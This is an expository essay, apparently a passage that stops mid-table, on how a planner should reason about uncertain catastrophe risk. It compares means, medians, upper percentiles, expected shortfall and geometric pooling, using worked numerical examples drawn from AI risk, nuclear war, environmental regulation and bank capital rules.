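Returns also diminish as spending grows. Suppose that spending s billion dollars removes a fraction 1 − exp(−s/10) of the risk in every world. The first $10 billion removes 63% of the risk, and the next $10 billion removes 63% of what remains. The planner should stop when another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, here at $15.4 billion. If her mean risk were twice as high, she should stop at $22.3 billion, so doubling the mean raises her budget by less than half. To set a budget, she therefore needs an estimate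 of what spending achieves as well as the mean risk. The economist Charles Jones's model of spending on AI safety also uses such an estimate.

### What the spender can change

To find the covariance, the planner has to divide her uncertainty into worlds, and she can do this in many ways. The critic who proposed the two-coin bet made this point with urns. Someone will draw a ball from an urn, with a 10% chance that it is dangerous. That 10% could come from two equally likely urns with risks of 9.9% and 10.1%, from two equally likely urns with risks of 1% and 19%, or from a 90% chance of an urn with a risk of 0.1% and a 10% chance of one with a risk of 99.1%.

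With the 0.1% and 99.1% urns, the choice of urn almost settles the outcome, so prevention is hopeless if the spender can act only after that choice, but not if she can influence it. The table compares a measure that cuts the odds of a dangerous ball by a tenth, whichever urn is in use, with one that moves a percentage point of probability from the worse urn to the better one.

| Possible risks | Fall in risk from cutting the odds within the urn | Fall in risk from shifting the choice of urn |
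|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% | 0.91 points | 0.002 points |
| 1% or 19% | 0.83 points | 0.18 points |
| 0.1% or 99.1% | 0.02 points | 0.99 points |

The 0.1% and 99.1% urns are the worst case for one measure and the best case for the other. The critic advised dividing the worlds by things the measure cannot affect, because any other division can mislead, then working out the measure's effect in each world and averaging the results.

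This matters for Bates's calculation that the risk of an AI catastrophe is more likely than not to be below 3%. He surveyed experts on how likely it is that safe AI systems will prove much harder to build than unsafe ones. The critic imagined that a quarter of them answer close to 0% and three quarters close to 100%. If the experts are thinking of the difficulty as a fact of nature, safety work could do little, since it would be either unnecessary or hopeless. But they might instead be thinking about who will be able to build AI systems. If anyone can, many builders will have no staff working on safety, whereas if only a few rich companies can, they might solve the problem easily. A government could change who is able to build the systems, so the same answers would leave it plenty to do. Bates did not ask which of these the experts had in mind, so we cannot infer from a large share of safe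 worlds that prevention is worth little.

### A risk that recurs

Suppose the planner now faces the risk every period instead of just once, at a constant level she does not know. Her chance of surviving 50 periods is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, in the 0.1% world and 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%, in the 2% world. In the 40% world it is less than one in 100 billion. Weighted by her credences, her overall chance of survival is 68%. If she instead treated her mean of 4.66% as the known risk in every period, she would calculate a chance of 0.9534⁵⁰, or only 9%.

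| Periods | Chance of surviving them all | Same, if the risk were known to be 4.66% | Mean risk in the next period, after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 4.66% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 3.20% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 78.8% | 1.04% |
| 10 | 84.0% | 62.1% | 0.68% |
| 50 | 68.0% | 9.2% | 0.41% |
| 100 | 58.3% | 0.8% | 0.23% |

The two survival figures differ because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. The 40% world accounts for most of the mean risk, but she has only 10% credence in it, so it can add at most 10 percentage points to her total chance of catastrophe, however long the exposure lasts. More generally, the chance of surviving n periods, (1 − p)ⁿ, is a convex function of p when n is greater than 1, meaning its graph curves upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average, so E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E[p])ⁿ.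 For a single period the function is a straight line and the two sides are equal, which is why the mean was enough for a one-off event.

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. After 50 safe periods, the planner multiplies her initial credence in each world by the chance of surviving that long in it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. She now has 83.9% credence in the 0.1% world, 16.1% in the 2% world and practically none in the 40% world, which gives a mean of 0.41%. Surviving one period lowers the mean by Var(p)/(1 − E[p]), where Var(p) is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The mean would therefore stay the same if her distribution had no spread. With her initial distribution, the first safe period lowers it by 1.46 percentage points.

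In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) applies the same reasoning to a radioactive particle of an unknown isotope. Its rate of decay is constant, but an observer considers every rate from zero up to some maximum equally likely. After a long time t without decay, the observer should put the rate at about 1/t. The particle's expected remaining lifetime therefore keeps growing, although only the observer's estimate has changed. Similarly, the failure rate of a mixed batch of components falls over time, because the weak ones fail early and leave the sturdy ones behind. According to *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020), Proschan introduced mixtures of this kind in 1963.

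Forecasters of nuclear war often overlook this effect. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* starts with a 5% chance of war per year, set high to make the difference easy to see. The chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.6% if 5% is a known, fixed rate, but 17% if it is a first estimate that peaceful years will lower. With more realistic inputs, the chance of war within a century is 76% under a fixed rate and 57% under an uncertain one. The exact gap depends on how uncertain the forecaster is at the start, but simply compounding an uncertain annual figure over a century will overstate the risk.

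The planner's mean risk can never fall below 0.1%, the lowest risk she considers possible. Ord shows that the Lindy effect fades in the same way whenever the hazard is certain to exceed some fixed level. The effect can persist when the hazard grows as a power of time, but not when it grows exponentially, which may be why a person of 90 cannot expect more remaining years than a person of 30. Past survival is a poorer guide to the future if the world is becoming more dangerous.

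The calculation also depends on the danger persisting. A comment on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* distinguishes state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which come with a single transition. The commenter counts AI as a step risk. Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, mostly from AI, so it would be a mistake to assume that later centuries carry the same risk.

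For human extinction, past survival may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors can look back, as in the particle collider's safety case. This is disputed, but the planner's 68% does not depend on the answer, because she calculates it before the 50 periods begin.

### Which measures help in the long run

Repeated exposure changes which measure the planner should prefer. Suppose that each of the three measures, once in place, works in every period.

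| Measure | Fall in the risk of catastrophe over 1 period | Fall over 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk in every world | 2.33 points | 8.7 points |
| Remove all risk in the 0.1% and 2% worlds | 0.66 points | 22.0 points |
| Halve the risk in the 40% world only | 2.00 points | 0.0001 points |

Making the safer worlds perfectly safe was the worst choice for one period, but it is easily the best for 50. Halving a recurring 40% risk only postpones the catastrophe, on average from the third period to the fifth. The extra time has some value to the people who live through it, but a planner who wants civilization to last 50 periods should pay almost nothing to halve the risk and would pay a lot to cut it to 0.1%.

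Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that advocates of reducing existential risk often overstate its value in this way. Two of the mistakes he identifies are confusing the risk over a whole future with the risk in one period, and ignoring the background risk that remains after a measure takes effect. A measure that gets humanity through one dangerous century secures a long future only if later centuries are safe. His criticism is strongest in worlds like the 40% one. It has less force in the 0.1% world, where a civilization that avoids one catastrophe can expect to last about 1,000 more periods.

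### The parallel with discount rates

Economists found the same pattern when they asked how much a benefit in the distant future is worth today. At a constant discount rate r, a dollar received t years from now is worth exp(−rt) dollars today. This discount factor shrinks with time just as the chance of surviving a constant risk does. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that when the rate is uncertain, we should average the discount factors rather than the rates.

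Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. At the average rate of 3%, $1 million in 100 years is worth about $50,000 today. Averaging the two discount factors instead gives $187,000. At 200 years, this method gives 27 times as much as the average rate does, and almost none of the value comes from the 5% case. The effective rate is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor. These weights match the planner's credences after surviving, with discount factors in place of survival probabilities. Weitzman proved that the effective rate tends towards the lowest possible rate as the horizon lengthens.

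*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this result to a disagreement about the risk of human extinction. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thought was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible has a mean of 0.055%. If that were the known rate, humanity would have a 0.4% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Averaging the survival probabilities under the two rates instead gives 18%, nearly all of it from the 0.01% case. A comment on *The discount rate is not zero* explains that the high rates stop mattering at long horizons, while doubt about whether the low rate is right leaves a constant penalty, which here is a factor of one half.

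Christian Gollier pointed out a gap in Weitzman's argument. One could just as well move all the costs and benefits to the future date and average the growth factors, exp(rt), and the effective rate would then rise towards the highest possible rate. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). An extra dollar is worth more to people in some scenarios than in others, and when they weighted each scenario by that value, both methods gave the same rate, which declines towards the lowest possible one. The planner needs no such adjustment for survival probabilities, because the law of total probability already requires averaging them.

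### Finding out before paying

In the single-period case, the planner might be able to buy a test that identifies her world before she decides on a measure. The value of information is the gain in expected value from learning something before choosing. The measure that halves the risk in every world is worth $0.5 billion in the 0.1% world, $10 billion in the 2% world and $200 billion in the 40% world, or $23.3 billion on average. At a price of $20 billion, she would buy it without a test and expect to gain $3.3 billion. With a test, she would buy it only in the 40% world, which has a probability of 10%, and gain $180 billion there. Her expected gain would then be $18 billion, so the test is worth the difference, $14.7 billion.

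| Price of the measure | Expected gain without the test | Expected gain with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | $22.9 billion | $22.9 billion | 0 |
| $5 billion | $18.3 billion | $21 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $20 billion | $3.3 billion | $18 billion | $14.7 billion |
| $30 billion | 0 (does not buy) | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| $100 billion | 0 (does not buy) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
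| $250 billion | 0 (does not buy) | 0 | 0 |

The test is worth nothing if the measure is so cheap that she would buy it in every world, or so expensive that she would buy it in none. It is worth most, $17.7 billion, when the measure costs $23.3 billion, because at that price her mean risk leaves her indifferent between buying it and not. If every world had a risk of 4.66%, the measure would still be worth $23.3 billion, but the test would be worth nothing whatever the measure cost. Two planners with the same mean risk should therefore pay up to the same amount for a measure they must decide on today, but the amounts they should spend on research may differ greatly.

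Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose an alarm goes off 90% of the time in the 40% world and 10% of the time in the others. An alarm raises her credence in the 40% world from 10% to 50%, and no alarm lowers it to about 1%. If the measure costs $20 billion, she should buy it only after an alarm, and the test is worth $11.4 billion. The value of a perfect test is the most she should pay for any research into which world she is in.

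Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017) adapted this calculation to global catastrophic risks (GCR). Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, so Barrett avoided putting a price on the disaster and compared options by their risk reduction per dollar. He first finds the cost per unit of risk reduction for the best option before research. He then calculates what the risk reduction from the best option after research would cost at that rate, and subtracts that option's actual cost. The average difference is the most that perfect information is worth.

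Barrett's example compares a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion stockpile holding a year's food for everyone on Earth. The food would also help people survive a nuclear war. When the comparison includes nuclear war, the stockpile has an 80% chance of being more cost-effective, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. When nuclear war is left out, the asteroid programme has a 99.9% chance of being more cost-effective, and the value of perfect information drops to $400 million. Barrett offers these figures only as an illustration, and his inputs are rough. His simple model puts the annual chance of nuclear war anywhere between zero and one in 1,000. His formula can also give information a positive value when it would not change the choice, so his figures are not directly comparable with the planner's.

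### When to wait

Research takes time, and the danger continues in the meantime. Suppose that waiting for a perfect test forfeits a fraction d of the measure's benefit. At a price of $20 billion, waiting is worth 18 − 20d billion dollars, against $3.3 billion for buying now, so she should wait unless the delay forfeits more than about 73% of the benefit. At a price of $5 billion, waiting is worth 21 − 23d billion dollars, against $18.3 billion, so a delay that forfeits 12% of the benefit is already too long. Waiting makes sense for expensive measures that she may well regret, if the answer will come soon, but rarely for cheap measures that she would probably buy anyway.

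Irreversibility can favor either waiting or acting now. If she cannot get her money back after building something useless, she has a reason to wait. But she cannot undo a catastrophe either, and some measures work only if they come early enough. If the $20 billion measure has to be in place before the test can finish, waiting gives her nothing and she should buy it now for its expected gain of $3.3 billion. She may also be able to pay a little to keep the measure available while the test runs, an option worth up to $14.7 billion, the full value of the test. Barrett notes that decisions about timing could complicate his framework considerably, and that for many dangers an early measure will reduce the century's risk more than a late one.

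Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens is a very expensive way to learn about the risk. If the risk recurs, five safe periods will lower the planner's mean from 4.66% to 1.04%. But a planner who puts off spending for those five periods faces a 12.4% chance of a catastrophe, an expected loss of $124 billion. In the 40% world, where prevention is worth most, the chance is 92%.

### Sites that share one unknown risk

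The planner may be responsible for several sites at once, such as reactors of the same design. Analysts often estimate the failure rates of identical components from the same data, so an error in one estimate is an error in all of them (Choi 2017, *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*). Nuclear engineers call this problem state-of-knowledge correlation.

Suppose two sites share the same risk p, which depends on which world is real, and fail independently within any given world. The chance that both fail is E[p²], or 1.61%. If each site had a known risk of 4.66%, that chance would be 0.22%. The expected number of failures is 0.0932 either way, so the mean is enough if losing two sites is exactly twice as bad as losing one. But suppose losing one site costs $1 trillion and losing both costs $10 trillion, perhaps because each could have replaced the other. The expected loss is then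 $222 billion if the sites share one unknown risk, and $111 billion if the risk is known. With ten sites, the chance of losing at least five is 3.7% under a shared unknown risk, about 800 times the chance under a known risk of 4.66%.

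## The median and other percentiles

If the risk in the planner's 40% world could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, her mean could be anywhere from 2.66% to 8.66%. Her median is 0.1% across that whole range, so people who disagree about the risk in the worst world can still agree on the median.

### The case for the median

Extrapolation makes the mean look even less reliable. Suppose five statistical models fit the record of past wars equally well but give different figures for the annual chance of a war that kills everyone. Four put it at one in a billion, one in ten million, one in a million and one in 100,000, and the fifth puts it at one in 100. The mean is about 0.2%, and 99.9% of that comes from the fifth model. The median is one in a million, and would stay there even if the fifth model gave 50%. An analyst who suspects that the fifth model is an accident of curve-fitting will prefer the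 median. But, as with the planner's worst world, the fifth model's effect on the mean is a reason to investigate that model first.

Economists usually call percentiles quantiles. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) gives two reasons for their appeal: they are robust, meaning that extreme values hardly affect them, and ordinal, meaning that they require only a ranking of outcomes. Every distribution also has a median, whereas a quantity with a very fat tail may have no finite mean. This can happen with the damage from a catastrophe but not with its probability, which cannot exceed 1 and so always has a mean.

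Finding the median or any other quantile requires only a ranking of outcomes, a property called ordinality. Letter grades, careers and online ratings can be ranked, but there are no agreed distances between them, so any average of them depends on numbers that somebody made up.

The median is also harder to manipulate than the mean. Rostek imagines a government that asks citizens how dense a highway network they want, from 0 for no highways to 1 for the maximum. If the government builds the average of their answers, people have a reason to exaggerate. In a group of ten, a citizen who wants 0.47 and expects the others to average 0.5 should answer 0.2 to bring the average down to 0.47. If the government builds the median answer, nobody can gain by lying. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare at every population size, even though the government's goal was to maximize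 total welfare. Experts on a panel who want to influence a budget might have similar reasons to exaggerate.

### Axioms for choosing by a quantile

Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a working paper that he published as an article two years later, proposed using quantiles to choose between options. The chooser first picks a number τ between 0 and 1. She then lists each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches τ. The outcome at that point is the option's τ-quantile, and she chooses the option whose τ-quantile is best. In symbols, with u for utility,

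Q_τ = the smallest z for which P(u ≤ z) ≥ τ.

With τ = 0.5, she maximizes the median. A lower τ makes her more cautious. At τ = 0, she judges each option by its worst possible outcome, which is one form of maxmin.

Manski proved that someone who ranks options by the median or another quantile of utility makes the same choices if she replaces her utilities with any others in the same order. He offered no axioms for this rule, but later authors did. Christopher Chambers showed in 2009 that quantiles are essentially the only rules that use just the ranking of outcomes and respect stochastic dominance. A rule respects stochastic dominance if it never ranks one option below another when the first is at least as likely to reach every level of utility.

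Rostek derived the rule from five axioms in Savage's framework of acts and states of the world. Two standard axioms require that the chooser can rank all acts consistently and is not indifferent between all of them. Another two ensure that her choices reveal probabilities that add up properly and that she can divide events finely enough to measure them. The distinctive axiom, pivotal monotonicity, replaces the sure-thing principle. It requires every act to have a "pivotal" event, whose outcome the chooser treats as typical. Changing the other outcomes does not affect her preference, as long as those better than the typical outcome stay at least as good as it and those worse stay no better than it. Rostek describes this as picking a typical outcome and discarding the tails.

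De Castro and Galvao (2019), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, extended the rule to decisions made over many periods. Their 2018 working paper has a simpler central axiom, also called ordinality. It requires that a person who prefers one act to another not reverse that preference when all the outcomes are replaced by others ranked in the same order.

That axiom is reasonable for letter grades, but hard to accept for a planner who knows that a catastrophe is far worse than the cost of preventing it. In the umbrella example, changing the outcomes' values without changing their order reversed which choice maximized expected utility. A median maximizer would carry the umbrella in both cases, because she ignores how much the outcomes differ.

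### Quantiles of outcomes and quantiles of a probability

These axioms concern quantiles of outcomes, such as money or lives. The planner's median risk of 0.1% is a quantile of a probability, so the axioms don't justify using it. Rostek proved that anyone who obeys them, with τ strictly between 0 and 1, acts as if she had a single probability for every event. The planner's probability of catastrophe is her mean risk of 4.66%, so she must start from the mean even if she maximizes a quantile of outcomes.

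A median maximizer would pay nothing for the programme that removes a tenth of the risk, because the median outcome is no catastrophe with or without it. She would still pay nothing if the risk were 49%. A quantile maximizer with τ = 4.5%, however, would pay almost the full $1 trillion. Without the programme, the risk is 4.66%, which is above τ, so the outcome that counts is a catastrophe. The programme lowers the risk to 4.19%, which is below τ, so the outcome that counts becomes safety. With τ = 4%, she would pay nothing, because the risk is above τ either way. De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022), in *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Utility Models*, found similar all-or-nothing behaviour in investors who maximize a quantile of their return and can hold a risk-free asset.

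Rostek's insurance example supports the same conclusion. If insurers offer full cover at a fair price, everyone who is averse to risk in the usual sense buys it. Among quantile maximizers, only those with τ = 0 insure fully, and some buy no insurance. Rostek advises against using quantile maximization where the spread of outcomes is a concern, as it is in decisions about catastrophes.

### What the median leaves out

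The axioms don't support using the median risk, but a planner could still use it as a rule of thumb. Her median can stay the same even if the worst world becomes much more dangerous or much more likely. If new research raised the risk in that world from 40% to 99%, her mean would rise from 4.66% to 10.56%, but her median would stay at 0.1%. If she had 50.1% credence in a risk of 0.1% and 49.9% credence in a risk of 99%, her median would still be 0.1%, although her overall probability of catastrophe would be 49.5%.

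The median misses the benefits of prevention in the same way. Halving the risk in the 40% world is worth $20 billion in expectation, but it leaves the median at 0.1%, so a planner who cared only about the median would be indifferent to it even if it were free. Manski noticed that his own rule can also leave a person indifferent between two options when one is clearly better. He suggested breaking ties with a second criterion, then a third if necessary. A planner who did this would accept the measure if it were free but refuse it at a price of one dollar, because the median net benefit would then be minus one dollar and there would be no tie to break.

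Medians also do not sum across hazards. Suppose the planner faces several independent hazards, each with the same three possible risks and credences as before. The table compares the sum of their median risks with the median and mean of the combined risk, which is the probability of at least one catastrophe.

| Number of hazards | Sum of the medians | Median combined risk | Mean combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
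| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 7.9% | 24.9% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 40.4% | 28.4% |

With seven hazards, the chance that at least one is in its 40% world is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The median combined risk is therefore above 40%, although each hazard has a median of 0.1%. Seven agencies that each relied on the median for their own hazard would spend almost nothing, while a single agency that relied on the median combined risk would overestimate the danger, because that median is well above the mean.

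The seven medians alone do not determine the combined median. If all seven hazards were certain to be in the same kind of world, the combined median would be only 0.7%. Means are easier to combine. The expected number of catastrophes is 7 × 4.66%, or about 0.33, however the hazards are related. If the hazards are independent, the mean combined risk is 1 − (1 − 0.0466)⁷.

### How a defender might reply

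A defender of the median can say that ignoring the difference between 40% and 99% is an advantage, because nobody can tell those figures apart for an event that has never happened. This argument is fair when the figures are guesses, but weak when research has produced good evidence for the higher one, because the median ignores that evidence too.

A defender of the median can reply to the complaint that medians don't add up by saying that the planner should take the median only once, over everything she is responsible for. She then has to decide which hazards to include. Adding a seventh hazard to a list of six raises the mean combined risk by 3.5 percentage points but raises the median from 7.9% to 40.4%.

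Taking the median over many decisions at once works better when the stakes are small and the bets are independent. In the two-coin bet, the median result of a single play is a loss of $20, but the median total from 1,000 plays with fresh coins is about the expected gain of $5,000. A person who chose the policy with the best median result would accept such bets. She would also avoid fanaticism, taking the ten certain vaccinations over the eccentric donor's coin, which has a median of one. Considering many decisions together doesn't help with a catastrophe that would end the series.

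The median also creates a difficulty for decisions made over time. Under the law of iterated expectations, a person's mean estimate today equals the probability-weighted average of the means she might hold after learning something. De Castro and Galvao point out that quantiles, which include the median, do not obey this law. Suppose a planner has 40% credence that a risk is 0.1% and 60% that it is 40%, so her median is 40%. A study will soon give one of three equally likely results. Two of them would raise her credence in the lower risk to 60%, and the third would rule out the lower risk. Her median therefore has a two-thirds chance of falling to 0.1%, although her mean today, 24.04%, equals the average of her three possible future means.

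De Castro and Galvao proved that a quantile maximizer can still make consistent plans if she works backwards, taking the quantile of the next period's value at each step. If this planner did the same, she would take the median of her three future medians and get 0.1%, instead of the 40% she would get without the study. Her answer would depend on whether a study was due, even if she could not act on its results.

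### Upper percentiles as a form of caution

Someone who thinks the median leads to too little caution can choose a higher percentile, as regulators often have. For example, US agencies have reported a 95th-percentile cost of carbon emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1986 guidelines on cancer called for a "plausible upper bound", an estimate that the true risk would almost certainly not exceed.

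Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, explain how the EPA arrived at such estimates. Its analysts estimated how much of a substance escapes into the environment, how much people take in, and how likely a given dose is to cause cancer. They leaned towards high figures at each stage. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. They assumed that the person at greatest risk spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones, and used results from the most sensitive strain. They also converted animal doses to human ones by surface area instead of weight, which raised estimates based on mice about thirteenfold.

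The effects of these choices multiply when a risk is the product of several factors. If analysts use twice the expected value of each of five independent factors, their estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk. For a dry-cleaning solvent, choosing between two values for each of three factors changed the estimated risk by a factor of 35,000. If five factors are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain, the product of their 95th percentiles has only about one chance in 8,500 of being too low, compared with one in 20 for the 95th percentile of the risk itself.

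Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection is that an upper bound exaggerates a risk more when less is known about it, which can change the order of risks. Exaggerating every risk equally would not. A twofold difference between estimates of how many lives air bags would save was considered large, but estimates for carcinogens often differed by a factor of 100, so an upper bound exaggerates the risk from carcinogens far more. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If regulators ban B and people switch to A, more of them will get cancer.

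Something like this nearly happened in 1985, when the EPA decided to tighten its limit on lead in petrol. It estimated that a sharp cut would keep 150,000 children's blood lead below potentially hazardous levels and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, a carcinogen. The EPA had estimated the danger of benzene by extrapolating from workers exposed to far higher doses and applying the result to the whole population. For lead, it counted only harms observed near current levels of exposure, and its estimate for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Lead still appeared much more dangerous than benzene, so the mismatch did no harm here.

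Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended using the mean. In one of their examples, chemical A has a known cancer risk of one in 10,000 per year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of one in 1,000. A regulator who looked at upper bounds would choose A, but B's mean risk is one in 20,000, half of A's. Risk aversion doesn't affect an individual's choice, because both chemicals have the same possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer. If a whole population used B, everyone would share one unknown risk, and some people think many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted this, but argued that even if it is true, it justifies placing a higher value on preventing such disasters, not inflating their probability.

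Regulators disputed how far the criticism applied to them. The Cato Institute's *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter printed in reply, insisted that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration relied on best estimates, not upper bounds. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the agency's director of health standards later defended his profession against the charge of excessive caution. The EPA's record gives the critics some support. According to Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, every re-evaluation the EPA had proposed by the late 1980s lowered the estimated risk, generally about tenfold. If the original estimates had been unbiased, some should have gone up.

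A high percentile can be lower than the mean, although Nichols and Zeckhauser assumed that an upper bound is higher. If the planner's credences were 60%, 36% and 4%, her 95th percentile would be 2% and her mean 2.38%. For a lognormal risk with a very small median, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile once the uncertainty is wider than a factor of about 220 either way. When the tail is fat, which is when caution matters most, a percentile chosen for caution can therefore be less cautious than the mean.

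### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Banks ran into the same problem with value-at-risk, a percentile of a bank's possible losses over a set period. If the 99% value-at-risk is $10 million, the bank has at most a 1% chance of losing more than that, but the figure does not show whether it would then lose $11 million or $11 billion. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, used value-at-risk to decide how much capital they had to hold against trading losses. O'Reilly's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* explains that the early rules used a ten-day period and a 99% confidence level.

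Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions for a good measure. Adding cash to a portfolio should lower its measured risk by the amount added. Doubling every holding should double the risk. A portfolio that never does better than another should not have a lower risk. Finally, the risk of two portfolios together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks, a condition called subadditivity.

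Value-at-risk can break the fourth condition. Suppose two bonds each have an independent 4% chance of failing, and each loses $100 if it fails and nothing otherwise. Each has a 95% value-at-risk of zero, because a 4% chance of loss is below the 5% cutoff. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is $100.

Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases. For one bond, those cases are a 4% chance of losing $100 and a 1% chance of losing nothing, so the average is $80. For the pair, they are a 0.16% chance of losing $200 and a 4.84% chance of losing $100, so the average is $103.20.

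| Holding | 95% value-at-risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One bond | $0 | $80 |
| Two different bonds | $100 | $103.20 |
| Two units of the same bond | $0 | $160 |

A bank could look safer on value-at-risk by putting all its money into one bond, even though spreading the money would lower its expected shortfall.

The Basel Committee proposed switching from value-at-risk to expected shortfall in May 2012 (Central Banking, *Basel Committee proposes scrapping VAR*). Its second consultation, *Fundamental review of the trading book*, said the change would "better capture 'tail risk'". According to a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, *Revised market risk framework* (2017), weaknesses in the old rules had left banks with far too little capital against trading losses before the financial crisis. The new standard followed in January 2016 and uses a 97.5% level for expected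 shortfall. If losses follow a bell curve, this gives almost the same figure as a 99% value-at-risk, so the change matters mainly for portfolios with fatter tails.

Not everyone thought subadditivity was a good reason to switch. *Subadditivity re-examined*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, found that value-at-risk satisfies the condition in most practical applications. Rau-Bredow (2019) questioned the condition itself, because a merger can create new risks. The planner's two sites show how a combination can be worse than its parts, since losing both was ten times as bad as losing one. Expected shortfall also lacks the robustness that made percentiles attractive, because it averages the losses that analysts know least about.

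For the planner, a 4.66% chance of losing $1 trillion has a 95% value-at-risk of zero and an expected shortfall of $932 billion. The programme that removes a tenth of the risk would lower the expected shortfall to $839 billion. If she chose safety measures to minimize expected shortfall plus cost, she would pay up to $93 billion for the programme, 20 times its expected benefit. But if her mean risk were 10.56%, the programme would lower it to 9.5%. The worst 5% of cases would all still be catastrophes, so the expected shortfall would stay at $1 trillion and she would pay nothing. Bank regulators avoid this problem because they use expected shortfall to set a capital requirement. Rostek similarly notes that practitioners typically use value-at-risk to limit the options they consider, then choose the one with the best expected return.

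## Geometric means and the pooling of forecasts

Unlike the median, a geometric mean depends on every possible value of the risk, but it averages them as ratios. If the risk in the planner's worst world doubled to 80%, her mean would nearly double, but her geometric mean of odds would rise only from 0.47% to 0.56%. Many forecasters still prefer geometric means for pooling, which combines several people's probabilities for one event into one. "Geometric mean" can refer to an average of probabilities, of odds or of the values of outcomes, and the arguments for one do not carry over to the others.

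### Probabilities, odds and values

In the three-world example, the geometric means of the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe added up to about 95%, and the shortfall can be much larger. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time, and then tosses the chosen coin. The chance of heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities. Their geometric mean is √(0.99 × 0.01), or 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the two add up to only about 20%. A single zero is even worse, because it makes the geometric mean zero even if a planner has 99% credence that the risk is 50% and only 1% credence that it is zero.

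The geometric means of forecasts for success and failure may not add up to 100%, so the usual fix is to rescale them. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) illustrate this in *Opinion Pooling* with three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The geometric means are 43.8% for success and 45.8% for failure, which add up to 89.6%. Dividing each by that total gives 48.9% and 51.1%. The geometric mean of the odds gives the same answer, and it gives the correct 50% for the two biased coins.

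When odds are pooled, a single forecast of 0% still forces the result to zero, and if another forecaster says 100%, the result is undefined. The result can also depend on how finely the forecasters divide the possibilities. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, one forecaster gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and a second gives the reverse, so both give rain a 50% chance. Pooling "rain" against "no rain" gives 50%, but pooling heavy rain, light rain and no rain separately gives a total of 48.5% for rain.

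In *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, Harwood defends choosing between gambles by the geometric average of their outcomes' values. This is the product of the values, each raised to the power of its probability. Suppose a gambler with $100 can bet on a coin that increases her wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Her expected wealth after one toss is $105, but the geometric average is √(150 × 60), or about $95. If she keeps betting her whole fortune, one head and one tail leave her with $90, and after many tosses she will almost certainly have lost nearly everything. Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality" is a related idea.

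The logarithm of Harwood's average is the expected logarithm of value, so the rule amounts to maximizing expected utility, with utility equal to the logarithm of value. The rule takes the probabilities as given, so the planner would still use 4.66% as the probability of catastrophe. It gives her no reason to take a geometric mean of her possible risks. It also fails if a catastrophe has a value of zero, because the average is then zero at any risk above zero and only perfect safety would improve it.

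### Updating before or after pooling

*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a person who knows nothing about a subject and hears from two experts, one who puts a probability at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. Linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which is 5.5% with equal weights. Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, takes a weighted geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1/9 and 1/99, so the pooled probability is 3.2% with equal weights.

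Suppose the two experts are forecasting a catastrophe when a warning sign appears. They agree that the sign had a 90% chance of appearing if the catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies her odds by nine.

| | First expert | Second expert | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 10% | 1% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
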